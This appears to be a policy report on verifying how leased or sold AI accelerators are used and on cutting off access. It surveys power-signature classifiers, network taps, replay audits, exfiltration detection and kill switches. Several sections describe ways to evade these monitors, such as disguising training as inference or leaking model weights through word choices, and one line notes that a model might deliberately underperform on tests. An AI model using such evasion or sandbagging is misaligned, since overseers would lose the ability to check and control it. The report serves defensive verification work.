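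The classifier did worst when the evader could study how an earlier version worked. It caught only 43% to 87% of these attacks, even after being trained on others like them. An operator should therefore keep its classifier secret and update it often.

Training on several GPUs at once was much harder to disguise, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of those attempts. This is encouraging because training a large model takes thousands of chips. However, the largest test used eight GPUs in one server, and nobody has yet shown that the result holds for 10,000.

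#### The rhythm of a whole building

An operator might instead look at the power use of the entire site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) starts from the fact that a large training job uses more power while its chips calculate and less while they communicate with each other, in a cycle of about a second. Work for many separate users doesn't follow a shared cycle.

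The rhythm of a training run's power use drifts as chips heat up or one slow component delays the rest, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can track a changing signal. They tested it on simulated five-minute power recordings from a data centre running one main job alongside several small ones. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, while wrongly flagging 1% of recordings in which the main job was inference.

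A site's existing meter may be too slow for this. Kimpson and colleagues' method worked with two readings a second, but detected only 33% of the runs with one. One reading a second was enough for Rahman and Tajdari because they had nine figures from every chip, whereas Kimpson and colleagues had a single figure for the building.

A 1% error rate would also produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, since a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a day, which reduced false alarms to about one site in a thousand per day. A tenant could hide the rhythm by varying how much work the chips do in each cycle. The most successful version of this escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of simulated runs. It also made training less efficient, requiring 93% more computing to get the same result in a small experiment with a real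 model.

All the power recordings came from a simulation, because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. The simulation of training relies on published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulation of inference themselves and have not compared it with a real site. The method also detects any regular cycle, including some innocent ones. Testing a finished model on a huge batch of questions might produce a similar pattern, and so might some scientific programs.

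*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in identifying workloads with a verifier's own probe on one GPU's power cable. The probe would be unnecessary if the operator's own readings were trustworthy.

#### What a classifier can settle

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work from its power use would be difficult if a well-resourced government was trying to hide it. The newer experiments show that operators can classify ordinary tenants' work much more reliably, but none has tested this on a real cluster of thousands of chips against such an opponent. For now, a classifier's result gives an operator grounds to ask a tenant what it is running, but closing an account on that evidence alone would be unsafe.

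The distinction may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that models can now gain ability from extra computing when they answer questions, as well as from training. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a smaller amount of training, is also becoming more powerful. A tenant could therefore stay below every training limit and still run a very capable system. The total number of operations and the customer's identity would still be useful, since neither depends on classifying the work.

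### What each arrangement leaves visible

How much of this evidence a verifier can get depends on who administers the machines.

| Arrangement | Who knows the users | Who holds the usage records | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cloud in the customer's building | AWS knows the accounts; the customer knows the people | AWS, and the customer for its own accounts | Accounts and capacity, but not the contents of memory |
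| Provider-managed software on the customer's hardware | Customer | Customer | The state of the software; usage if the contract provides for it |
| Disconnected system | Customer | The operators on site | Nothing until someone brings records out |
| Outright sale | Buyer | Buyer or its contractor | The buyer's identity at the time of sale |
| Leased chips in sites the user arranges | Tenant | Whoever administers the servers | Rent payments |
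| Chain of separate firms | The specialist operator, for its direct customers | The specialist operator; the landlord has power readings | The operator's identity |

The provider-run site gives a verifier the most information. Organisations that share an AI Factory use separate accounts, so AWS can attribute chips to each of them. However, AWS might not know if an approved company lent its login to someone else. AWS also offers to work with customers on programmes to monitor and audit access to their data, and a customer could ask for one that covers logins.

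After an outright sale, the buyer often holds every record a verifier would want, and it may also be the tenant. Rahman and Tajdari consider this harder than monitoring a cloud customer, because an owner that controls all the software could alter the nine readings or replay old ones from innocent work. They conclude that the hardware would have to protect and sign the readings. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already signs some data on its newer chips, but it was not designed to classify work, and a buyer outside the compulsory groups can decline to install it.

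Sellers can recover some visibility by contractually requiring the buyer to keep allocation logs and admit an auditor. They should ask for these terms before delivery, when they can still refuse to ship.

### Privacy and the case for reporting only totals

Tenants have good reasons to object to this monitoring. Login records identify employees, and usage records can reveal when a company started training a new model and how much it spent. The operator may also compete with the tenant, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their readings contain no code, data or model weights. Leaving these out protects the most valuable secrets, but a rival would still want to know, for example, that a 10,000-chip training run had begun in March.

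*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes to limit the intrusion by monitoring only the few companies that use enough computing to build the most advanced models. It adds that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR protect individuals more strictly than companies. The operator would keep the detailed records and give a regulator only high-level figures unless an investigation or court case required more. For general statistics on AI computing, it would combine many customers' figures and remove their names.

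Removing names protects customers only when there are many of them. At the invented site, a "site total" would be the single tenant's own figure, so protection has to come from reporting less detail and restricting who may read it. Every six months, an operator could report the tenant's ultimate owner, its total operations, the most chips it held at once, the number of unexplained chip-hours, and whether the classifier flagged sustained training. None of these would give the date a training run began.

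A verifier that receives only totals cannot tell whether the operator added them up correctly. It could send an auditor to recalculate the totals for a few randomly chosen days from the detailed logs, without taking copies away. The operator would have to commit to the contents of the logs beforehand, for example by giving the verifier a hash of each day's log at midnight. If the operator later changed an entry to hide the 500 chips, the log would no longer match its hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the log's contents, so the tenant loses no privacy. An entry that was false from the start would still match the hash, so the auditor would also have to compare the log with the number of chips running in the building.

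## Checking use when the site is not trusted

Hashed logs stop an operator from changing its account later, but the operator and a tenant can still agree on a false account at the start. Suppose countries A, B and C are allies and have signed an agreement with a rival state that forbids training runs above 10^25 operations. The rival sends a verifier to the invented site. The provider, the host and the tenant may all want to mislead the verifier, perhaps on their governments' orders. Baker and colleagues designed their verification scheme for this situation, in which even the chips' designer and manufacturer may be helping to deceive the verifier.

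They split the checking of declared and undeclared uses into four claims:

1. The site really did the work it declared.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The known chips did no other large-scale work.
4. There is no hidden collection of chips elsewhere.

Under the proposed procedure, the site would first declare its work in detail. For a training run, it would record the data, the settings, the random numbers and copies of the model's weights saved along the way. Devices that the site cannot secretly alter would record traces of what the machines did. The verifier would then choose a random sample of the declared work and repeat it on computers both sides trust.

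Scher and Thiergart apply such methods to three policy goals: locating chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and showing that tests of a model are authentic. They concluded in 2024 that most of the methods needed years of development. An inspector allowed to read all the code would need little new equipment, but few governments would show a rival the code of their best models.

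| Method | What it measures | Claim it supports | Equipment at the site | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps between servers | A sample of the data that servers exchange | The known chips ran only the declared work | A tap on each server's network connection | Analysis method unsolved |
| Gateway at the edge of the building | A hash of everything that enters or leaves | Results that left came from declared work | A device on every outside connection | A design, not yet built |
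| Power sensors | Electricity use over time | The chips' activity fits the declaration | Sealed sensors on racks, servers or chips | Tested on one GPU |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the declared result recurs | The declared work really happened | Stored records, and trusted computers on or off site | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-resistant servers | Operations, memory or communications | The server ran only permitted work | A sealed enclosure with its own processor | 2–5 years |
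| Small groups of chips with slow outside connections | The rate of data between groups | The chips took no part in a large training run | Restricted network equipment and cameras | Under 1 year |

The periods are Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates of development time.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Inside a data centre, taps could sit on the connections between servers, which carry around 100 gigabytes per second. Tapping individual chips would reveal more, but their connections are about ten times faster, often proprietary, and built into the same package as the chip's memory, so the hardware would have to be redesigned first.

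Even at server level, the 1,250 servers at the hypothetical site could exchange 125 terabytes per second. A tap that stored a random 0.01% of this traffic would still leave the verifier with about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) a day.

The captured data include kernels, the small programs that tell an accelerator which calculations to do. The verifier could re-run a sample of kernels to confirm that each does what the site says. It would then have to show that thousands of kernels together amount to the declared program and nothing more, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. If the tenant uses confidential computing, the tap records only encrypted data, so the site would have to release the keys to the trusted computers or switch the encryption off.

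Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose watching the connections between the data centre and the outside world instead. There is much less traffic there, and a model trained in secret is of limited use if it can never leave the building. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would work as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as padding and port numbers. Where the new values must be random, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the outcome.
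2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, because a cheat could otherwise send a message through the length of the gaps between them.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the site a copy of that signal. The site can therefore confirm that nothing except hashes is going to the verifier.

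Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the site has to produce the matching data for the trusted computers to examine. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching a site that had misreported one record in 1,000.

The design's main attraction is that neither side needs to trust a processor supplied by the other. However, it covers only the cables. A technician could carry a model out on a drive, and a hidden radio could send out a short message. The site could also compute in secret, as long as the results stayed inside. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet tested the design on hardware.

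### Power sensors

A hostile operator could falsify the GPU readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training. A sensor that belongs to the verifier avoids this weakness, because the operator would have to change the computation to change what the sensor records.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Training stood out from inference mainly when the chip updated the model's weights, which inference does not do. Memory speed limits that step, so the chip's power use drops briefly.

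They then tried four ways to make training look like inference, and tested each against a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the attempts in three cases. The disguise that was hardest to detect hid small updates to a few added weights among large amounts of inference, and the classifier caught only 48% to 88% of these attempts, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator who cheated would need considerably more chips or time.

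These results come from one chip, and the largest model tested had 21 billion parameters. Covering the invented site the same way would take 10,000 probes. Using one sensor per rack would cut this to 313, but each sensor would combine the signals from the rack's 32 accelerators. The verifier would also need seals or cameras to stop anyone from moving a sensor to a decoy machine.

#### Accounting for every chip-hour

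Sensors can also help check that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. For this check, the verifier has to estimate how efficiently the site used its chips. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

Suppose the tenant at the hypothetical site honestly declares 1.04 × 10^25 operations in a month, achieved at 40% utilisation. The chips were on for 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier believes that a skilled operator could have reached 50%, it will estimate that the declared work needed only 5.76 million chip-hours. The other 1.44 million, a fifth of the total, will look unexplained even though the tenant hid nothing.

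Assuming 40% would remove the false alarm, but a tenant that really reached 50% could then finish the declared work early and use the spare fifth of the time for undeclared work. The verifier therefore has to assume a high figure, and Baker and colleagues suggest that it could offer engineering help to operators who fall short. Repeated calculations also complicate the estimate, because chips often redo some steps in training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared as 10^25 operations could physically take 1.5 × 10^25.

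Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing each site with its own past behaviour instead. An inspector would read the code of a few common, permitted jobs while recording their power use and network traffic. Afterwards the inspector would need only the sensor readings, and would ask to see the code again if the readings no longer matched the recorded pattern. They estimate that this would take less than two years to develop. However, a tenant that changed its software every week would trigger repeated inspections, and the inspector would need some assurance that the code shown was the code running.

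### Re-running a sample of the work

Taps and sensors give indirect evidence. Repeating the work is a more direct test, but the verifier cannot simply retrain the model and compare the results, because two honest runs of the same procedure that start from different random weights end with different, equally valid models (*SciCheck*, 2026). The verifier can instead rerun a short stretch of training. If the site has committed to the weights at one point and to the next batches of data, a few steps from there should give almost exactly the recorded result.

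#### Computers both sides trust

The site will not hand its weights to a rival, and the verifier will not trust an answer from the site's own computers. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" of computers that the verifier supplies and guards. The site's side controls the surroundings, so it can block wires and radio signals, search people as they leave, and limit the output to something as brief as "compliant" or "not compliant".

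Re-running 1% of the invented site's work would take about 100 accelerators. Checking inference takes less compute, because a model processes existing text roughly three to ten times faster than it generates new text. If all the site's work were inference, 10 to 33 accelerators could check 1% of its output.

The verifier could use the same room to test the second claim, that declared work follows the rules. It would run its tests on the declared model and compare hashes to confirm that the site was using the same weights. Scher and Thiergart caution that such a test is only as good as its questions, since a developer might deliberately make its model underperform.

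#### Experiments on training

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a system to check fine-tuning that a client has paid another company to do. The company records every training step and seals the records with hashes. The auditor chooses steps at random only after the records are sealed, then loads the nearest saved state before each one and repeats the training up to the chosen step. In experiments on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched the originals bit for bit.

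Checking ten steps of a 200-step run has a 5% chance of catching a single false step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if ten are false. Xia and colleagues tried to improve on this by checking more of the steps whose records looked odd. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests of tampering with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When updates were skipped instead, the records mostly looked normal, and the targeted audit took 38% longer than random sampling. The researchers used known attacks to calculate how many steps to check, which a real auditor could not do.

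A treaty verifier has an easier task in one respect, because a single skipped step hardly matters. It needs to catch a site that invents a large share of its declared work, and about 59 checks would probably catch one that had faked 5%. But the experiments covered only fine-tuning, and none repeated steps from a run spread over thousands of chips, where one step may involve all of them.

Exact matches also depend on controlling the hardware and software. *OVIG* (2026), which describes training checks by a committee, notes that honest replays can differ slightly because devices round numbers and add them in different orders. A verifier with different chips must therefore allow some tolerance, and someone cheating can try to keep their deviations small enough to pass.

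#### Records that pass the test and are still false

A site could write "training" code that ignores the training data and copies in weights it prepared earlier. Re-running that code would reproduce the declared result, so the verifier also has to establish that honest training was the only practical way to produce the record.

Baker and colleagues discuss several defences. Both sides could choose the starting weights and the order of the data at random, which would prevent a cheat from arranging them to reach a model it already had. The verifier could also require the code to have the ordinary structure of a training program, and test whether each saved model remembers the data it saw most recently, as real models tend to. But a fixed random order does not suit training methods in which the model generates its own data as it learns, and researchers have tested the defences against only some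 possible attacks.

A site could also join the beginning of one run to the end of another. The only false step would be at the join, so checking a random sample of steps would probably miss it. Testing every step quickly, for example by looking for a sudden jump in the weights, is a better defence than testing a few steps carefully.

#### Experiments on inference

A site that claims to serve a large model could secretly serve a smaller or compressed version and use the chips it saves for forbidden training. For each token of output (a word or part of one), a model calculates the probability of every option, and the software picks one using a random number. If the site records the seed used to generate those numbers, a verifier can repeat the choice to check for this.

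Rounding differences occasionally change the chosen token even at an honest site. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test of whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the DiFR method could distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

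Rinberg and colleagues apply the same idea to theft. An attacker who controls a server could smuggle out a model's weights by encoding them in the choice of words in ordinary replies. In their test on a 30-billion-parameter model, checking the word choices limited this hidden channel to less than 0.5% of its theoretical capacity, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. The false-positive rate was about 0.01%.

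The remaining hidden channel could still be substantial at a large site. Cankaya and colleagues convert the result to about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. If every accelerator at the invented site produced 2,000 tokens a second, the figure they assume, the channel could carry 2 megabits per second. A one-terabyte model would take about 46 days to leak, but a small file would take only moments. They think developers can narrow the channel further by making inference exactly repeatable, which some software already does under fixed conditions.

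Checking for months also produces more false alarms. A daily test that is wrong 1% of the time has a 97% chance of flagging an honest site at least once in a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a method that keeps the chance of any false alarm below a chosen level, however long the checking continues. Some attacks that leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected over 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about 8,500 tokens, so the method protects whole models much better than short secrets.

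A cryptographic proof attached to each result can let someone check it without re-running the model, and the proof reveals nothing about the model. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that generating such proofs takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Meta's LLaMA 2, released in 2023. At 100 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours.

### Servers that run only permitted work

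A verifier could avoid much of this reconstruction if the servers blocked forbidden work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. This processor could encrypt and sign the chip's communications, record its activity or enforce rules about what it runs. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a sensor would trigger deletion of the secret keys, and the owner could also configure the system to destroy the chip.

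*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes enclosures that respond to tampering from cheaper ones that only show signs of it. The cheaper kind is good enough where inspectors can visit and misuse need not be stopped at once. Either kind could surround one chip or an entire rack. Cooling is a serious obstacle, because a sealed B300 server would have to shed 14.5 kilowatts of heat, far more than the small security devices whose techniques engineers could borrow.

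Putting the second processor beside existing chips would be quicker than redesigning the chips, and Scher and Thiergart think it could be retrofitted. Both sides would also have to agree on the rules, which could be a list of approved programs, such as inference with a particular model on a particular type of server. A list would suit a bank that runs the same model all year, but a research laboratory would constantly need new approvals. The processor could also be used against its owner, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

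A simpler method is to restrict the network. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections they have calculated for the model's weights, whereas chips answering questions only need to send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a site into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections outside it.

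At the hypothetical site, this would make 78 groups of 16 servers, with two servers left over. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, and each token took 200 bytes to send, a group would need about 51 megabytes per second. At that speed, sending the gradients for a one-terabyte model would take more than five hours, whereas ordinary training sends them about once a second.

Inspectors could check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, without reading any code, which explains the short development time. The method may not keep working, though. Developers are finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, and a group that generates video would legitimately need much more bandwidth than one that generates text.

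### Combining layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which would cover all four claims by itself if fully developed. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps and physical sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

Suppose the tenant at the invented site secretly trains a model on 500 accelerators. Assume, for illustration, that taps would detect this 80% of the time and power sensors 70% of the time. If the two methods fail independently, both miss the training in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, so the verifier detects it in 94%.

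They may not fail independently. The site might omit the 63 servers that hold those chips from the inventory, so that nobody installs a tap or a sensor on them. One bribed contractor might install both sets of devices, or a flaw in the trusted cluster might corrupt the analysis of both. Let *s* be the chance of such a shared failure, and keep each layer's own detection rate the same. The chance that both layers miss the training is then:

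*s* + (0.2 − *s*)(0.3 − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

| Chance of a shared failure | Chance that at least one layer detects the training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 15% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% |

In the last row, the taps fail only when the shared failure occurs, and the sensors always fail with them, so the sensors add nothing to the 80% that the taps achieve alone. Using separate suppliers, separate installers and an inventory drawn from shipping records could therefore help the verifier more than improving either device.

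Adding layers of verification at the known site also does not help find a hidden one. If the verifier has a 94% chance of detecting forbidden training at the known site but only a 30% chance of finding a secret building, a sensible cheat will use the secret building. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a scheme by its weakest claim, which here is the 30% chance of detection.

The human layers of verification help because they do not share the devices' flaws. Hiding servers or altering a sensor takes accomplices, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so governments could start them soon. But a state can confine a violation to a few people whom it vets and watches, and automated AI research will reduce the number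 of people who need to know.

### The provider as a witness

A provider that still owns or services the machines can supply evidence that nobody else easily can. It knows which chips it shipped and which have stopped responding, and its technicians might notice a disconnected sensor during a repair. It could also lend identical machines to the trusted cluster and show the verifier how much power and time a declared job should take.

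In this example, though, the provider's government is allied with the site's government, and the provider would lose its rent if the verifier closed the site down. The provider also controls the software that produces much of its evidence. If it also designed the chip, it holds the firmware-signing keys and could make a false log and a false attestation agree. A verifier that counted the provider's logs and attestations as two independent layers would be in the last row of the table.

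Checking a customer's work on the provider's own machines carries a similar risk, because a hidden flaw could falsify the replay. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same work on other kinds of hardware that the verifier trusts. Simulating the suspect chip on other processors is possible only for small samples, since one expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

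If country A sided with the verifier instead, the host would have reason to suspect the provider of spying or sabotage. The host could reasonably demand to inspect any device the provider installed and to watch the provider's technicians work.

Baker and colleagues suggest a way to use the provider's evidence without assuming that the provider is honest. The agreement could require cloud companies and host governments to report violations, which they should notice before an international verifier does. If the taps at the site later revealed a month of undeclared training that the provider had never reported, the failure to report it would be evidence that the provider had helped.

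## Limiting or ending access

If a tenant were proven to be training a forbidden model, someone would still have to cut off its access to stop it. Who can do so depends largely on the arrangement the parties chose at the start. The available measures, from mildest to most severe, are suspending accounts, withholding models and updates, stopping repairs, disabling machines remotely and taking the hardware back.

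| Arrangement | Suspend accounts | Withhold models and updates | Stop repairs and parts | Stop machines remotely | Take the hardware back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cloud in the customer's building | AWS, and the customer for its own users | AWS | AWS | AWS, while connected | Probably AWS, with the host's cooperation |
| Provider-managed software on the customer's hardware | Customer | Google | Hardware seller | Customer; Google only through its software | Customer's lenders, if the machines secure a loan |
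| Disconnected system | Operators on site | Google | Hardware supplier | Nobody outside | Owner, if that is not the customer |
| Outright sale | Buyer | Chip designer and model suppliers | Seller or server maker | Buyer | Buyer's lenders, if the machines secure a loan |
| Leased chips in sites the user arranges | Tenant or site partner | Chip designer and model suppliers | Depends on the lease | Tenant or site partner | Financing vehicle, after a default |
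| Chain of separate firms | Specialist operator | Operator and its suppliers | Hardware supplier | Specialist operator | Operator or its financier |

In every arrangement, the host can also cut the power.

### Suspending accounts

Within minutes, an operator can close an account or reduce the number of accelerators it may use. Cloud companies already do this widely, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If a Chinese company bought the tenant at the invented site and nobody had a licence, the provider could cut the tenant from 10,000 accelerators to fewer than 330 without entering the building. It could restore access just as quickly if the report of the purchase proved wrong, so suspension is a good first response to uncertain evidence.

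This measure doesn't work on on-premises chips that customers administer themselves. The same paper says it doesn't work on any on-premises chips, but AWS runs the control plane of an AI Factory even though the machines are in the customer's building. After an outright sale or at an air-gapped site, a verifier would have to ask the buyer or the site's staff to close the accounts, and they may be the people under suspicion.

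A suspended tenant still needs access to its data. Under SpaceX's contract to rent computing to Google, Google remains the owner of its content and models, according to contract wording quoted by the newsletter robonomics in *SpaceX*. Ownership does not guarantee access to the files after a suspension, so a contract should also give the tenant a fixed period to copy its data out.

### Withholding models, updates and spare parts

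A supplier that runs a model in its own data centre can withdraw it at once. If the model file is stored on the customer's premises, the customer can usually keep using the model. The supplier could prevent this by keeping the decryption keys and refusing to release them the next time the model starts, but an air-gapped site would need to store the keys locally.

Machines that stop receiving updates keep working, but their security flaws go unfixed. Withholding updates is one of the few steps Google can take at a site that runs its disconnected product. It puts little pressure on the site, however, because outsiders cannot easily reach the flaws.

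Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, compares this kind of dependence to the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that several allies fly. The aircraft has no kill switch, but it needs constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data, and a former US defence official said that the United States could block all of these. Accelerators need much less outside support and can run the same model for years without new data from the manufacturer.

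Withholding spare parts gives a supplier even less leverage in the short term. At about 45 failures a year, the invented site would lose 225 accelerators over five years. A host without replacements could swap chips between servers so that the failed ones occupied only 29 of the 1,250. The real loss would be larger, because older machines may fail more often and power supplies and fans fail too. The host could still run most of the site until the chips were obsolete.

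### Disabling machines remotely

The operator of a connected site can stop a server in seconds through its control plane or management controller, but the host can prevent this by unplugging the network cable.

A kill switch built into the chip would be harder to avoid. In *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 column, Sharma found no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it had disabled customers' chips over an export violation. Sharma warns that chipmakers can shut chips down through telemetry, but also explains that telemetry only measures a chip's condition, so engineers would have to build in a separate mechanism to act on the measurements.

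A chip designer could try to get the same result by signing a firmware release that would not run, but someone would still have to install it. AWS can update its own servers remotely, but a buyer that administers its own machines could refuse the release, and an air-gapped site would receive it only if someone carried it in.

### Taking the hardware back

Repossession ends the tenant's use completely, but it is slow because the owner has to end the contract, enter the building and remove the machines. The invented site's 1,250 servers would weigh 260 tonnes in their packaging, not counting racks and network equipment. If the host refused entry, the provider would need a court order in country B, and the court might have to consider a local law that protects the tenant.

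After an outright sale, the seller has no claim to the machines. A lender might have a claim if the buyer used them as collateral for a loan, and country B's authorities might be able to confiscate them for a breach of local law.

An owner that recovers the machines also has to find a use for them. Leasing them to a new tenant in their existing racks would usually be cheaper than shipping them home, but either option could require an export licence.

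### Notice periods and defaults

A supplier that can technically cut a customer off may have promised not to. Anthropic's prospectus shows how much such promises vary. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the September draft of the prospectus, says that about 80% of the planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage.

| Supplier | Commitment | How the agreement can end early |
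|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in leases | Neither side can cancel, except on a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | Mostly non-cancellable; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Mostly non-cancellable; similar shortfall terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft commits a material breach and does not correct it |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

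The SpaceXAI figure is a maximum and comes from the public filing in late October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December. The initial lock-in periods end in January and March 2027. If notice were sent on the day each period ended, supply would stop in late April and late June.

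SpaceX asked for the short commitment. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that SpaceX would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but might need the capacity back if computing became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and that the press release did not mention this right. After the lock-in, SpaceX would hardly need that right, because the termination clause in its filing, quoted by Willison (2026), lets either party leave on 90 days' notice with no other condition.

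SpaceX also develops Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's biggest cloud suppliers have competing models too. Anthropic warns in its filing that these cloud suppliers could favour their own models in pricing or in access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A non-cancellable contract gives Anthropic some protection, because a supplier that took back the promised chips for its own models would be in breach. A 90-day clause mainly gives Anthropic time to find a replacement, and 90 days may not be enough when every supplier is short of chips.

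The protection also makes it harder to cut off a customer that misuses the hardware. If the lessor can cancel only on a default, the lease needs to define diversion, forbidden use and refusing an inspection as defaults. Otherwise the lessor might have to leave the machines with a customer that does these things but keeps paying rent.

According to Reuters, Anthropic warned that certain payment or performance defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately and limit its use of the Broadcom loan that might help to pay it. This gives a tenant a strong reason to correct a breach quickly. But lenders might hesitate to declare a default, because Broadcom's guarantee covers only part of their losses and few other companies could take over the chips.

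Notice periods are also too long for an emergency. At 40% utilisation, the hypothetical site could perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, about three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The operator therefore needs a separate right to suspend access immediately for specified reasons, such as a failed location check that the host cannot explain.

### The dispute over remote shutdown

Supporters of remote shutdown want a remedy that works when the host refuses to cooperate. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could require new chips to prove their location in order to function. Kellerman quotes a similar proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which a chip that moved to an unauthorised area would deactivate or limit itself. A smuggled chip would then be worth little even if nobody found it.

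A bipartisan bill in the United States would create comparable powers over AI models by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful ones to be throttled or fully shut down (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). It covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day. The fines could persuade a company with assets in the United States to comply, but they would do little to stop one beyond the reach of American courts.

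Nvidia opposes hardware kill switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because one weakness could disable chips everywhere, and its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, in which researchers found flaws that could let outsiders tamper with the system.

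The argument about a single weakness is strong, although customers already run a similar risk. A thief with Nvidia's firmware-signing key could write malicious firmware that the chips would accept. But the thief would still have to get it installed, whereas a kill switch would work without the owner's agreement. Limiting the switch to data-centre accelerators would keep it out of the medical scanners, but the AI services that hospitals use would still be at risk.

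A complete shutdown can also hurt customers who did nothing wrong. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls this too drastic because it disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes hardware that slows a chip only when necessary. In an AI Factory that several organisations share, throttling one tenant's chips could leave the other tenants' chips running normally.

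Some supporters of location checks, including the CAIS Action Fund, reject kill switches too.

#### Suspicion in China and Europe

Chinese regulators doubt that location checks on AI chips would be used only to locate them. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, soon after Washington lifted its restrictions on exporting the chip, according to PC Gamer. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that the meeting also covered American efforts to track chips. The regulator asked whether location features could act as backdoors that gave the United States access to secure systems, and Nvidia denied that they could, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025).

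Buyers in friendly countries worry about American power more generally. Kellerman argues that a system for tracking and disabling chips would transfer a great deal of power to the United States, and expects it to strengthen European calls for "digital sovereignty". Europe has few alternatives for now. The EU has committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip production from 10% to 20% by 2030, but Kellerman cites an estimate that the share will reach only 11.7%.

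*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise treats the main objection to remote disabling as political. Several countries could share the power so that none could use it alone, but so far researchers have only outlined this idea.

### Licences that expire unless renewed

Sending an "off" command has an obvious weakness, because a smuggler can shield a chip from outside signals. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops by default. It would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling some essential function, and would work as follows:

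1. Each block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations fail.

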